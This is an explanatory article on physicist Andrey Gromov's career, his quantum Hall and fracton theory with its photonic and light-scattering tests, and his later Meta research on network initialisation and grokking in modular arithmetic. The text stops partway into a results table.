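# Andrey Gromov: from condensed-matter theory to AI research at Meta

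## Education, academic posts and the move to Meta

Andrey Gromov is a theoretical physicist who works on artificial intelligence at Meta. He took his doctorate in condensed-matter theory, held faculty posts in physics at Brown University and the University of Maryland, and has published research from Meta since January 2023. His early papers are about electrons in strong magnetic fields and particle-like objects that cannot move freely through a material. His recent papers are about neural networks (the programs behind chatbots and image recognition) and how they learn. The geometer Mikhail Gromov shares his surname, as does the physicist Nikolay Gromov, who has been at King's College London since 2010 according to the entry *Nikolay Gromov* in INSPIRE HEP, a database of particle-physics research.

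### Many particles and many weights

Condensed-matter theory is the branch of physics that explains how matter behaves when very many particles interact. A cubic centimetre of copper contains more than 10²² electrons, too many for anyone to solve an equation for each. Theorists make progress because large systems often behave in orderly ways that their separate parts do not, which physicists call emergent behaviour. Freezing is an example, since it can happen to a glass of water but not to a single molecule. Emergent behaviour is especially marked in the materials Gromov studied, whose bulk properties depend more on how the particles interact than on what the particles are, according to Brown University's *Brown physics faculty member earns 2022 Sloan Fellowship* (2022).

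To describe emergent behaviour, physicists write effective theories, which keep only what matters at the scale they are studying. The equations for water in a pipe, for example, include pressure, density and velocity but not molecules. An effective theory is useful when it yields results beyond those used to build it. Much of Gromov's physics consists of building such theories. *Bimetric Theory of Fractional Quantum Hall States* (Gromov and Son, 2017) describes a fluid that electrons form in a strong magnetic field, using a changing geometry in place of the individual electrons. Gromov and Son fixed the theory's dimensionless constants by matching one quantity to an earlier microscopic calculation, then used the theory to derive several other known properties of the fluid.

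A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number *p*, which is how hours add up on a clock. If *p* is 97, there are 97², or 9,409, possible questions. The network trains on only some of them (49 per cent in one of Gromov's runs). Training loss measures its error on those questions, and test loss measures its error on the rest. A network that had memorised its answers would have a low training loss and a high test loss. Answering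 the unseen questions correctly is called generalisation, and it is the usual evidence that a network has learned a rule.

Condensed-matter theorists study systems with very many simple parts and orderly behaviour overall, and large neural networks are similar. Gromov co-wrote *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026), which examines language models with up to 7 billion weights. Nobody can follow that many weights one at a time, yet together they produce regular behaviour. Test loss falls along a predictable curve as networks grow, with each doubling of the number of weights removing about the same fraction of the error that more weights could still remove (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026, *On the origin of neural scaling laws*). The curve is well measured, but its origin is in dispute.

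Maissam Barkeshli, a physics professor at the University of Maryland and Gromov's co-author on the scaling paper, has also drawn this connection. The university's *UMD Physicist Selected for Prestigious Simons Collaboration to Study Inner Workings* presents his background in emergent phenomena as the guide to his research on AI. The comparison has limits because electrons obey known laws, while engineers choose a network's design, data and training procedure and can change any of them.

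### From Stony Brook to Brown

Gromov wrote his doctoral thesis, *Geometric Aspects of Quantum Hall States*, at Stony Brook University, whose library dates it to December 2015. It argued that theorists had explained the electron fluids of the quantum Hall effect through topology while largely neglecting geometry (Gromov, 2015). His adviser was Alexander Abanov, one of four people named in the adviser field of the library's entry, which probably includes the whole examining committee. According to Stony Brook University's *Alexandre Abanov*, Abanov joined the faculty in 2000, works where condensed-matter theory meets mathematical physics, and was deputy director of the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics from 2012 to 2022. Abanov and Gromov also co-authored a conference talk in March 2015, *Thermal Hall Effect and Geometry with Torsion*, which credits a grant from the US National Science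 Foundation.

Gromov held two postdoctoral posts after his doctorate. The first was the Kadanoff fellowship at the University of Chicago, which he credited in a talk at the American Physical Society's March meeting, *Geometric Defects in Quantum Hall States* (2017). His paper with Dam Thanh Son from the same year lists the address of Chicago's Kadanoff Center for Theoretical Physics.

The second was at the University of California, Berkeley. Brown University confirms both posts but dates neither, so their order has to be worked out from other documents, some of which are unreliable. The Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, has a recording of Gromov's December 2014 talk *Geometric response of FQH states* (2014), and the talk's web page lists him at Berkeley. He cannot have worked there at the time, because three months later he spoke as a member of Stony Brook, and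 his thesis was still a year away. The institute's database most likely attached a later affiliation to an old talk.

The opposite error appears in the programme of a March 2020 conference, where Gromov chaired a session on fractons, the particle-like objects with restricted motion that he was then studying. The entry for one of the session's talks, Radzihovsky, Pretko and Hermele's *Fracton topological order via quantum elasticity duality* (2020), lists him at Berkeley, although he had joined Brown in 2019, according to the university. The 2017 Chicago documents and this outdated entry indicate that he was at Chicago first, then at Berkeley until 2019.

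As an assistant professor at Brown, Gromov won two awards for early-career researchers, an NSF CAREER grant and a Sloan Research Fellowship. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced the fellowships, which went to 118 researchers in the United States and Canada, on 15 February 2022. Brown's announcement is entirely about physics. It describes fractons as candidates for storing quantum information, because they are hard to destroy and move only in restricted ways, and says Gromov is developing new mathematics to understand them. In his own statement, he mentioned the excitement around highly correlated materials and possible uses in quantum computing.

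Yet he had already begun to work on machine learning. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* appeared in November 2021, three months before the Sloan announcement. It concerns the random weights that a network has before training starts, and Gromov continued this work with Tianyu He and Darshil Doshi in the 2022 paper *Autoinit*. He was a physics professor at Brown when he started on neural networks, before either of his next two changes of employer, so Meta can't have prompted his initial interest.

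### Maryland and Meta

The evidence for Gromov's next career steps comes mostly from bylines, which give each author's institution under a paper's title. The earliest byline with a Maryland address is on Gromov and Radzihovsky's *Fracton Matter* (2022), a review of fracton theory. Gromov followed the 2023 grokking paper with a conference talk on the same subject, *Grokking and emergent capabilities in deep learning* (2024). Grokking is a delayed and sudden rise in generalisation after a network has fitted its training data. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov's *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) is a third paper from 2026, alongside the two on scaling and on curvature. It is about how large a step to take in training as a language model grows.

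| Date | Work | Affiliation given for Gromov |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | Gromov and Radzihovsky | University of Maryland: Department of Physics and Condensed Matter Theory Center |
| January 2023 | Gromov, grokking paper | Meta AI, Menlo Park; University of Maryland: Department of Physics, Condensed Matter Theory Center |
| March 2024 | Gromov, conference talk | University of Maryland |
| January 2026 | Barkeshli and colleagues | Meta Superintelligence Labs, FAIR |
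| 3 February 2026 | Kalra and colleagues | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 4 May 2026 | Shigida and colleagues | Meta Superintelligence Labs |

According to his bylines, Gromov was at Brown in mid-February 2022, at Maryland by 11 November, and at both Maryland and Meta by January 2023, so he gained two affiliations in about eleven months. Bylines show an author's affiliation at publication, but not the day a job began, its terms or the reason for a move.

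His role at Meta in those first years is less clear. The grokking paper gives a Meta e-mail address as its only contact, which suggests that he held a working position there rather than a courtesy title. The conference listing of March 2024 gives only Maryland, but this doesn't show that he had left Meta in between, since conference listings have been out of date for him before. His funding may also explain the Maryland affiliation. The 2024 talk credits his CAREER award (number DMR-2045181), the Sloan Foundation and, through Maryland's Condensed Matter Theory Center, the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a federal research laboratory. All of this money was for his academic research, so Maryland was the natural affiliation to give. A part-time or visiting post at Meta alongside the professorship would fit these documents, though none of them mentions one.

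The letters DMR in the grant number stand for the NSF's Division of Materials Research. Gromov already held the CAREER award and the Sloan Fellowship at Brown, which described him only as a physicist of exotic matter. Two years later, at Maryland, he credited both awards in a talk about neural networks. American physics funding was therefore supporting his AI research for a time, and he was presenting that research to physicists, in a session called "Statistical Physics Meets Machine Learning".

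All three of the 2026 papers list Gromov at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division of Meta, and none gives a Maryland address for him. Only the January paper adds FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's long-running research laboratory. The absence of FAIR from the later two is weak evidence that he changed teams, because the February paper uses the same shorter label for every Meta author, and the company may simply have preferred it. Gromov describes himself as a research scientist at FAIR and an adjunct assistant professor of physics at Maryland. An adjunct post is a secondary appointment, usually for someone whose main job is elsewhere, and authors often leave such posts out of their bylines. The most recent dated evidence of where he works is the paper of 4 May 2026, which lists him at Meta.

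Gromov kept working with Maryland researchers after he stopped listing the university as his affiliation. Barkeshli, a co-author of the January paper, is on its physics faculty. Dayal Singh Kalra, the lead author of the February paper, lists Maryland as his second affiliation and did the work during an internship at Meta. Boris Shigida, of Princeton University, also worked on the May paper through an internship.

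Gromov's description of his interests changed over the same years, but he kept the word "emergent". In 2023, as an assistant professor at Maryland, he already described his physics research in the past tense, saying it had focused on emergent large-scale properties of strongly interacting systems, from quantum Hall states to liquid crystals. His current interest was a quantitative understanding of emergent properties in neural networks. His examples included grokking, abrupt changes in performance, and pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network. He has since described his general interest as the emergent behaviour of systems with many degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state. In a gas these are the positions and velocities of the molecules, and in a neural network the weights are the obvious candidates. His list of past topics includes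 deep neural networks alongside fractons, cold atomic gases and liquid crystals. He says all his efforts now go into the scientific foundations of AI, particularly of large language models.

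## Theory of quantum Hall states and fractons, and its laboratory tests

The quantum Hall effect, the subject of Gromov's thesis, occurs in a thin sheet of electrons at very low temperature, in a strong magnetic field perpendicular to the sheet. A voltage applied along the sheet drives a current sideways across it. The ratio of this sideways current to the voltage, called the Hall conductance, changes in steps as the field grows, with plateaus at values of νe²/h, where e is the electron's charge, h is Planck's constant and ν is a whole number or a simple fraction.

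The field bends the electrons' paths into circles, and quantum mechanics restricts their energies to evenly spaced values called Landau levels. Physicists measure the magnetic flux through the sheet in flux quanta, units of h/e, and each Landau level has room for one electron per flux quantum. The filling fraction ν is the number of electrons per flux quantum. At ν = 1 the electrons exactly fill the lowest level, and any further electron must enter the next one. This energy gap accounts for the whole-number plateaus even without any force between the electrons.

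At ν = 1/3, two-thirds of the places in the lowest level are empty. The electrons could arrange themselves in an enormous number of ways, which differ in energy only because the electrons repel each other. This repulsion favours one collective state with its own energy gap. Robert Laughlin wrote down a very good approximation to this state in 1983. Disturbances in this electron fluid carry a third of an electron's charge, although no electron has split. This is the fractional quantum Hall effect, and nobody can solve its full equations directly.

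Physicists call such phases topological because small changes do not affect the numbers that characterise them. Just as a dented ring still has one hole, the Hall conductance keeps its value when impurities move or the sample changes shape, as long as the gap remains. But different fluids can have the same ν, so theorists need more such numbers to tell them apart.

### Electrons on a curved surface

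One way to get such a number is to imagine the fluid on a sphere, where N electrons need N/ν − S flux quanta. S is a whole number called the shift. The Laughlin state at ν = 1/3 has S = 3, so ten electrons need 30 − 3 = 27 flux quanta. On a torus, whose total curvature is zero, they would need 30. The difference is three for any number of electrons. A fluid with the same ν but a different shift would need a different number of flux quanta on the sphere, so computer simulations there can distinguish the two.

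In 1992, Xiao-Gang Wen and Anthony Zee explained the shift S. Each electron in the fluid has an orbital spin s̄ = S/2, and curvature acts on this spin much as a magnetic field acts on charge, so curvature replaces some of the magnetic flux.

The shift fixes only the total number of electrons. In *Density-curvature response and gravitational anomaly* (2014), Gromov and Abanov worked out how the density varies from place to place when the curvature does. In units where e and h/2π equal one, their result is

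ρ = νB/2π + (νs̄/4π)R + (b/8π)ℓ²ΔR + …

Here B is the magnetic field, R is the curvature, and ℓ is the magnetic length, which sets the size of the smallest orbit. ΔR measures how the curvature at a point differs from the curvature around it. The second term accounts for the shift, and the new result concerned the third.

Gromov and Abanov assumed an energy gap and wrote down every term that the basic symmetries allow, which left many unknown coefficients. They then required the physics to look the same to observers whose velocities differ from place to place, a strong form of Galileo's principle of relativity. This linked the coefficients to one another. Finally they took the electron's mass to zero, choosing its magnetic moment so that the lowest level stayed well behaved, and found

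b = νs̄(1 − s̄) + c/12.

The chiral central charge, c, describes the edge of the fluid, where waves travel in one direction only. In the simplest states, c is the number of edge channels running one way minus the number running the other way. It also determines how much heat the edge carries. Such an edge has a gravitational anomaly, meaning that a quantum theory of the edge alone cannot conserve energy and momentum when the geometry changes. The interior must compensate for this. The formula relates this property of the edge to a quantity that an experimenter could in principle measure in the interior.

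Gromov and Abanov checked the formula against two cases where b was already known. For a filled lowest level, s̄ = 1/2 and b = 1/3, which gives c = 1. For the Laughlin state at ν = 1/3, a calculation by Can, Laskin and Wiegmann gives b = −1/6, and c is again 1. Both values of c are correct, since each fluid has a single edge channel. Can, Laskin and Wiegmann had found a similar relation for Laughlin states by a different method, so both groups deserve credit for the result. For other fractional states, Gromov and Abanov only conjectured that c was the edge's central charge.

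*Framing Anomaly in the Effective Theory of Fractional Quantum Hall Effect* (2014), which Gromov wrote with Gil Young Cho, Yizhi You, Abanov and Eduardo Fradkin, gave a more general argument. Theorists usually describe these fluids with a Chern-Simons action, a formula for the fluid's internal fields that does not involve distance. At ν = 1, the standard calculation from this action missed a geometric term that Abanov and Gromov had already found by direct computation. The framing anomaly, which Edward Witten had identified in the 1980s, explained the omission. A quantum theory adds up contributions from every possible configuration of a field, and on a curved surface nobody can define that sum without using distances. When Gromov and his co-authors included this effect, they obtained the missing term, with a coefficient proportional to c.

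Their result covers all Abelian states, in which swapping two excitations only multiplies the wave function by a phase, and the Read-Rezayi family of non-Abelian states, in which swaps can change the wave function in other ways. In that family c = 3k/(k + 2), which is 3/2 for k = 2, whereas an earlier method used by Cho, You and Fradkin gave a whole number. An erratum corrected mistakes in two equations in the non-Abelian part of the published paper. *Fractional quantum Hall effect in higher dimensions* (2024) avoids the calculation by adding auxiliary fields that cancel the anomaly from the start and recovering its effect from them.

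### Photons on a cone

Jonathan Simon's group at the University of Chicago tested part of this theory with light. In *Synthetic Landau Levels for Photons* (2015), Schine, Ryou and colleagues trapped laser light between four mirrors that did not lie in one plane, so that the light's cross-section rotated on every round trip. Rotation produces a Coriolis force, which has the same form as the magnetic force on a moving charge. The curved mirrors cancelled the centrifugal force. The photons therefore occupied Landau levels even though they have no charge.

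The group tuned the mirrors so that the pattern of light repeated three times around the centre. One third of the plane then determined the rest, and joining the two edges of that third makes a cone. A cone is flat except at its tip, so all its curvature is there. The device provided three such cones, which differed in the magnetic flux through the tip.

Wen and Zee's theory predicts how many extra quantum states should gather at each tip: 1/3, 0 and −1/3. The group measured 0.31 ± 0.02, −0.02 ± 0.01 and −0.35 ± 0.02, and from these obtained an orbital spin of 0.47 ± 0.01, compared with a predicted 1/2. The authors call this quantitative agreement, although the gap is three times the stated uncertainty. Gromov worked on the theory and interpretation with Simon, Nathan Schine and Ariel Sommer, and the Chicago experimenters built the device and took the data. *Nature* published the paper in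 2016.

The follow-up, which *Nature* published in 2019, used a rebuilt device with less optical distortion. In the preprint, *Measuring Electromagnetic and Gravitational Responses of Photonic Landau Levels* (2018), Schine, Chalupnik and colleagues measured three topological numbers. They found the Chern number, which equals ν for filled levels, by comparing how light passed clockwise and anticlockwise around about 285,000 triangles of points. The total was 1.00 ± 0.02. They determined the other two, the orbital spin and the central charge, from the amount and width of the extra density at the tip. Gromov and Tankut Can developed the theory for that step.

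| Landau level | Orbital spin, predicted | Orbital spin, measured | Central charge, predicted | Central charge, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.496 ± 0.004 | 1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.504 ± 0.003 | 1 | 1.3 ± 0.1 |
| Third | 2.5 | 2.505 ± 0.068 | 1 | 1.7 ± 0.4 |

The orbital spins agree closely with theory. The central charge agrees only in the lowest level, and the authors attribute the weaker results in higher levels to the limited field of view and to small errors in the orbital spin.

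The photons in both experiments did not interact, so the results concern the integer effect. They support the idea that curvature gathers particles in proportion to their orbital spin, but they do not test the formulas for Laughlin or non-Abelian states. Schine and colleagues point out that measuring either the orbital spin or the central charge would identify the state at the ν = 5/2 plateau, for which theorists have proposed more than nine candidates.

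Experimenters have since made fractional quantum Hall fluids from particles other than electrons. *Observation of Laughlin states made of light* (2019) reports one, and *Chiral Graviton Modes in Fermionic Fractional Chern Insulators* (2026) cites two later examples, made with ultracold atoms in 2023 and interacting photons in 2024. These systems are natural candidates for repeating the curvature measurements.

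### A fluid with its own geometry

The work described so far uses the geometry of the surface, which the theorist chooses. In 2017, Gromov and Son published a bimetric theory that adds a second geometry, which belongs to the fluid and changes by itself.

It describes an excitation that Girvin, MacDonald and Platzman had proposed in the 1980s, a density wave that exists in fractional fluids but not in integer ones. At long wavelengths the wave carries two units of angular momentum. Duncan Haldane had suggested that this reflected a hidden geometric property of the fluid. Gromov and Son made the idea precise with two metrics, which are rules for measuring distance. One describes the surface. The other, ĝ, fluctuates, and one can picture it as a small ellipse at each point of the fluid. The ellipse can stretch and turn but keeps its area. It looks the same after half a turn, which is why the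 excitation has spin 2.

The full action has three parts. The first, a Chern-Simons action, couples the fluid's topological properties to both metrics. The second raises the energy when ĝ varies in space, and the third pulls ĝ back towards the metric of the surface, which gives the excitation its energy gap. The first part contains a single time derivative, so the ellipse rotates in only one direction. Physicists call such one-way motion chiral, and they call the excitation a chiral graviton because the hypothetical particle of gravity is also a spin-2 ripple in a metric. The resemblance is mathematical, and the excitation exists only inside the fluid.

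The strength of the coupling to ĝ is (S − 1)/2, which equals 1 for the Laughlin state at ν = 1/3. For a filled lowest level, S = 1, so the coupling is zero and the excitation disappears, as it should. Two earlier theories, by Maciejko and colleagues and by You and colleagues, had given conflicting values for this coefficient. One was S/2, which does not vanish for the filled level.

Gromov and Son also predicted how the Hall viscosity, a sideways force that appears when the fluid changes shape and dissipates no energy, depends on the speed of the change. Under slow changes it is proportional to the shift S. If the shape changes faster than ĝ can follow, but still slowly compared with the electrons' orbits, the fluid should respond as if S were 1. At ν = 1/3 the Hall viscosity would then fall to a third of its value under slow changes.

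The theory holds only at long wavelengths and when this one excitation dominates the fluid's response. Gromov and Son expected it to dominate near a nematic transition, where the fluid starts to stretch spontaneously in one direction. Further from the transition, they had numerical support but no general argument. In *Fractional quantum Hall systems near nematicity* (2017), Nguyen, Gromov and Son compared the theory with a separate one based on composite fermions, particles that combine an electron with magnetic flux. Near the transition, for fillings close to 1/2, the two theories agreed wherever they could be compared.

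### Light scattering from chiral gravitons

Experimenters can detect the excitation's spin and direction with circularly polarised light, whose photons each carry +1 or −1 unit of angular momentum. If a photon enters the fluid with −1 and leaves with +1, it has transferred −2 to the fluid. *Chiral Gravitons in Fractional Quantum Hall Liquids* (2019), by Liou, Haldane and colleagues, describes this method for the Laughlin state and presents numerical calculations in which the excitation appears as a clear peak.

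Liang, Liu and colleagues carried out the experiment in a thin layer of gallium arsenide and published it in *Nature* in 2024 as *Evidence for chiral graviton modes in fractional quantum Hall liquids*. At ν = 1/3 and 2/5, the excitation appeared only with the polarisations that transfer −2 units of angular momentum, while at ν = 2/3 and 3/5 it appeared with the opposite polarisations. The peaks were sharp and changed markedly with temperature and filling. Kun Yang, who co-wrote the 2019 prediction, said in Florida State University's *Grasping gravity* that this was probably the first sighting of a spin-2 excitation in nature.

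The reversal also fits the bimetric theory. Exchanging the roles of electrons and empty states turns a fluid at ν = 1/3 into one at 2/3, and one at 2/5 into one at 3/5. In Gromov and Son's action, this exchange flips the sign of the term that sets the direction of rotation.

Gromov was not among the experiment's ten authors, and the result does not distinguish his theory from others. Haldane's geometric picture and the 2019 calculations also lead to a chiral spin-2 excitation, as does *Chiral Graviton Theory of Fractional Quantum Hall States* (2025), an alternative that starts from a different gauge symmetry. Testing the bimetric theory specifically would require measuring quantities such as the coupling (S − 1)/2 or the drop in Hall viscosity, neither of which can be determined from the polarisation of the light.

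A single fluctuating metric also does not describe all the expected excitations. Gromov and Son expected others of higher spin, and *Massive Higher-Spin Fields in the Fractional Quantum Hall Effect* (2024) proposes using pairs of photons to find one with spin 4. In 2022 Ajit Balram, Zhao Liu, Gromov and Zlatko Papić argued that some fractional fluids should have a second, high-energy graviton-type excitation. They based this on the parton description, which treats each electron as a combination of fictitious particles. By June 2026 experimenters had observed multiple chiral spin-2 excitations, which is evidence for the parton description.

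### Charges that cannot move alone

Gromov's work on fractons is linked to the quantum Hall effect. In the lowest Landau level, an electron's two coordinates are not independent, and the electrons' total momentum equals their dipole moment rotated by 90 degrees, so if momentum is conserved, the dipole moment is too. The same mathematics describes vortices, small whirlpools in a superfluid. Gromov wrote about vortices as fractons with Darshil Doshi, later his co-author on neural networks.

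The dipole moment is the sum of each charge multiplied by its position. If a charge of +1 moves from position 5 on a line to position 6, the dipole moment rises from 5 to 6, so the charge cannot make this move if dipole moment is conserved. With a second charge of −1 at position 3, the dipole moment is 5 − 3 = 2, and it is still 6 − 4 = 2 after both charges move one step to the right. The neutral pair can therefore move together, but a charge on its own is immobile and is called a fracton. Michael Pretko showed how theories similar to electromagnetism could include such conservation laws.

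These laws also slow the spread of charge. In ordinary diffusion, an uneven patch twice as wide takes four times as long to even out, but with a conserved dipole moment it takes sixteen times as long. Gromov and Radzihovsky report in their review that experimenters have seen this kind of slow relaxation in cold atomic gases.

Gromov's multipole algebra, which he published alone in 2019, organises the possible conservation laws. Each law corresponds to a polynomial P(x), and the conserved quantity is the charge density multiplied by P(x) and summed over all space. P = 1 gives the total charge and P = x the dipole moment. Conserving one of these quantities can require conserving others, because physics should not depend on the choice of origin. Moving the origin by a distance a turns x² into x² + 2ax + a², so a system that conserves the x² quantity must also conserve dipole moment and charge.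 In the algebra, the simplest such relation is [Tᵢ, Qⱼ] = δᵢⱼQ, where T shifts the system, Qⱼ is the dipole moment and Q is the charge.

A consistent set of polynomials determines the allowed currents and the fields through which fractons interact. The set need not treat all directions alike, which matters for lattice models. For example, in a version of Haah's code, a three-dimensional model from research on quantum memory, the dipole moment is conserved only in planes perpendicular to one diagonal of the cube.

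The clearest physical example of fractons is an ordinary crystal. Pretko and Leo Radzihovsky showed in 2018 that the equations for a two-dimensional quantum crystal are equivalent to a theory of fractons, and Gromov and Radzihovsky's review centres on this equivalence. A disclination, a point around which the crystal has an extra or missing wedge of material, corresponds to a fracton. Moving it one step would require inserting a half-line of atoms running to the edge, which no local process can do. A dislocation, the end of an extra row of atoms, corresponds to a pair of opposite charges. It can slide in one direction, but moving at right angles requires missing or surplus atoms.

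In November 2022, Gromov and Radzihovsky described the lack of laboratory realisations of fractons as the field's most vexing challenge, under the heading "Experimental void". Crystals contain the right defects, but observing an immobile disclination is weak evidence of fracton behaviour, because even missing atoms barely move deep inside a crystal. They suggested looking at films of solid helium, or at ultracold atoms close to the point where quantum fluctuations melt the crystal.

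Fractons had not provided a working quantum memory by then either. Brown had presented them as candidates for storing quantum information earlier the same year, but the review mentions memory only as one of the field's original motivations. The models best suited to memory need many quantum spins to interact at once, which is extremely difficult to achieve. Crystals avoid that difficulty, but the theory of their fractons lacks the vast number of equal-energy ground states found in the memory models.

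## Solvable models and experiments on small neural networks

Gromov's first two papers on machine learning, with Darshil Doshi and Tianyu He, address a problem with a network's initial weights. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The gradient for a weight in an early layer includes a factor for every later layer. Over fifty layers, factors of 1.1 multiply the gradient by about 117, which makes training unstable, while factors of 0.9 reduce it to about half a per cent of its size, so the early layers barely learn.

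In *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) found a way to measure this factor with little computation. A partial Jacobian records how strongly the units in one layer respond to small changes in the units of an earlier layer. They squared these responses, added them up and averaged over random choices of the weights. In a very wide network, this average eventually changes by the same factor, χ, at each further layer. Gradients explode if χ is above 1 and vanish if it is below 1. At χ = 1 the network is critical, a word physicists use for a system on the boundary between two phases. Others had already calculated this boundary for several kinds of network, but the new test doesn't require that calculation. In a deep network made of repeated blocks, the partial Jacobian between two neighbouring layers near the output gives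 χ directly.

The theory also explains why one common design is easy to train. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size. With both in the right order, and the residual connections at full strength, χ is 1 whatever the scale of the initial weights. In one experiment, an image-recognition network with 100 blocks trained well from a range of initial weights when its residual connections were at full strength, but when they were at half strength it trained well only close to the critical line. The authors had no comparable theory for transformers, the design that most language models use. They also warned that a network can train easily and still perform badly on new examples.

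*AutoInit* (He, Doshi and Gromov, 2022) turned the test into an algorithm that adjusts the scale of each layer's initial weights until the factor between neighbouring layers is as close to 1 as possible. Because the algorithm works on the actual network, it also corrects for the limited width that the theory doesn't account for.

### Grokking in a minimal network

A year before Gromov's grokking paper, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported grokking in small networks and named the effect in *Grokking*. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they discovered it by accident when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run, and the network became accurate in the meantime.

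Researchers soon disagreed about what caused grokking. Gromov cited one group that attributed it to competition between two parts of the network and another that attributed it to abrupt spikes in the training loss. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had argued that grokking required regularisation, which means changing training to favour simpler solutions. The best-known form is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

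Gromov looked for a minimal network that would still grok. His network has two layers of weights and computes n + m modulo p, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. It receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. Each hidden unit therefore uses one weight for n and one for m, and squares their sum. Each of the p possible answers has its own output, a weighted sum of these squares, and the network chooses the answer with the largest output.

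He trained the network with plain gradient descent, using all the training examples at every step, without regularisation, and it still grokked. The test loss climbed to a peak just before the network began to generalise, then fell. Regularisation and more elaborate training methods made grokking happen sooner and with less data. With too few training examples, the network memorised them and never generalised.

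### Weights made of cosines

The network is simple enough that Gromov could write down weights that solve the problem. Each hidden unit has a whole-number frequency k and three phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves along. Its weights are

- cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the first number, n
- cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the second number, m
- cos(2πkq/p + φ₃) for the output q

If A, B and C stand for the three angles, the unit contributes (cos A + cos B)² cos C to output q. The square contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying cos(A + B) by cos C then produces, among other terms,

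½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

The phases differ from unit to unit, but if φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every unit, they drop out of these terms, which then all reach their maximum when q is the right answer. Without this condition, the terms would normally cancel. Every other term in the expansion keeps a random phase, and with enough hidden units those terms nearly cancel.

For p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, the sum n + m is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The table gives cos(2πk(7 − q)/5) for each frequency k and each possible answer q.

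| Output q | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |

At q = 2 every angle is a whole number of turns, so the waves add up, while at the other outputs they cancel exactly. The network needs no division step because 7 and 2 are the same position on a circle with five places.

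This shows that the weights work, but training might have found different ones. Gromov measured φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ in the trained networks and found the values strongly clustered around zero. They were closest to zero with AdamW, a training method that includes weight decay. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do.

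Gromov tracked the weights during training with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure from localisation physics of whether a wave is concentrated in a few places or spread through a material. He split each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies, scaled the waves' strengths so that their squares added up to 1, and summed their fourth powers. The result is 1 if all the strength is in a single frequency, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if it is spread equally over 97 frequencies.

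In a run with AdamW, the average IPR rose slowly from the start, rose faster as the network grokked and kept rising after test accuracy had reached 100 per cent. It levelled off below the value for the exact solution because the trained weights still contained some noise. The weights thus changed more gradually than the accuracy, which jumped suddenly. Gromov expected the basic explanation to be "quite banal". Beyond a certain point, he suggested, the network can reduce its training loss further only by learning the right features.

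### Learning the rule from wrong answers

Doshi and He gave Brown addresses in 2022 and Maryland addresses by October 2023, so they probably moved with Gromov. Aritra Das worked with them at Maryland, and the four wrote a series of follow-up studies. Two appeared in 2024 at the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, according to ML Anthology's *Gromov, Andrey*.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, asked whether a network could learn a rule when many of its training answers were wrong. They trained networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using half of all possible questions (about 4,700), and replaced 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, the networks reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all the unseen questions correctly. With strong weight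 decay, they matched only about 65 per cent of the training answers, because they gave the correct answer wherever the training data had a wrong one.

The IPR showed how a network could memorise wrong answers and still generalise. Without regularisation, the hidden units fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. When the researchers removed units one by one, starting with the lowest IPR, the network lost the wrong answers but still did well on unseen questions. When they started with the highest, it kept the wrong answers but no longer generalised. This is better evidence for the role of the cosine weights than a rising IPR curve, since the researchers changed the network and observed the effect. Weight decay also favoured periodic weights in a one-layer transformer and a three-layer network.

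### Multiplication and harder functions

Gromov's 2023 solution covers any function of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m), such as n² + m². He had no formula for multiplication, although the network could learn it. For (n + m)² his formula was right only about half the time, because square roots modulo p come in pairs. The trained network reached about 97 per cent test accuracy on n² + m² + nm, but it never exceeded 1 per cent on n³ + nm² + m, even with 90 per cent of the data used for training. He did not know how to predict which functions the network would generalise on.

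The four researchers supplied the missing formula in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), using logarithms. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², adding the exponents gives their product as 2⁵. This equals 2¹ because the powers repeat every four steps, so the answer is 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Multiplication modulo p is therefore addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers in a different order, and the cosine weights work again once zero is treated separately. Networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 learned weights of this kind.

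The paper also proposes a rule for which functions a network can learn. The network should reach 100 per cent test accuracy if the function has the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)), where each number passes through its own function before the addition. The researchers tested this with networks of 5,000 hidden units, trained on half the data.

| Function | Test accuracy, p = 97 | Test accuracy, p = 23 |
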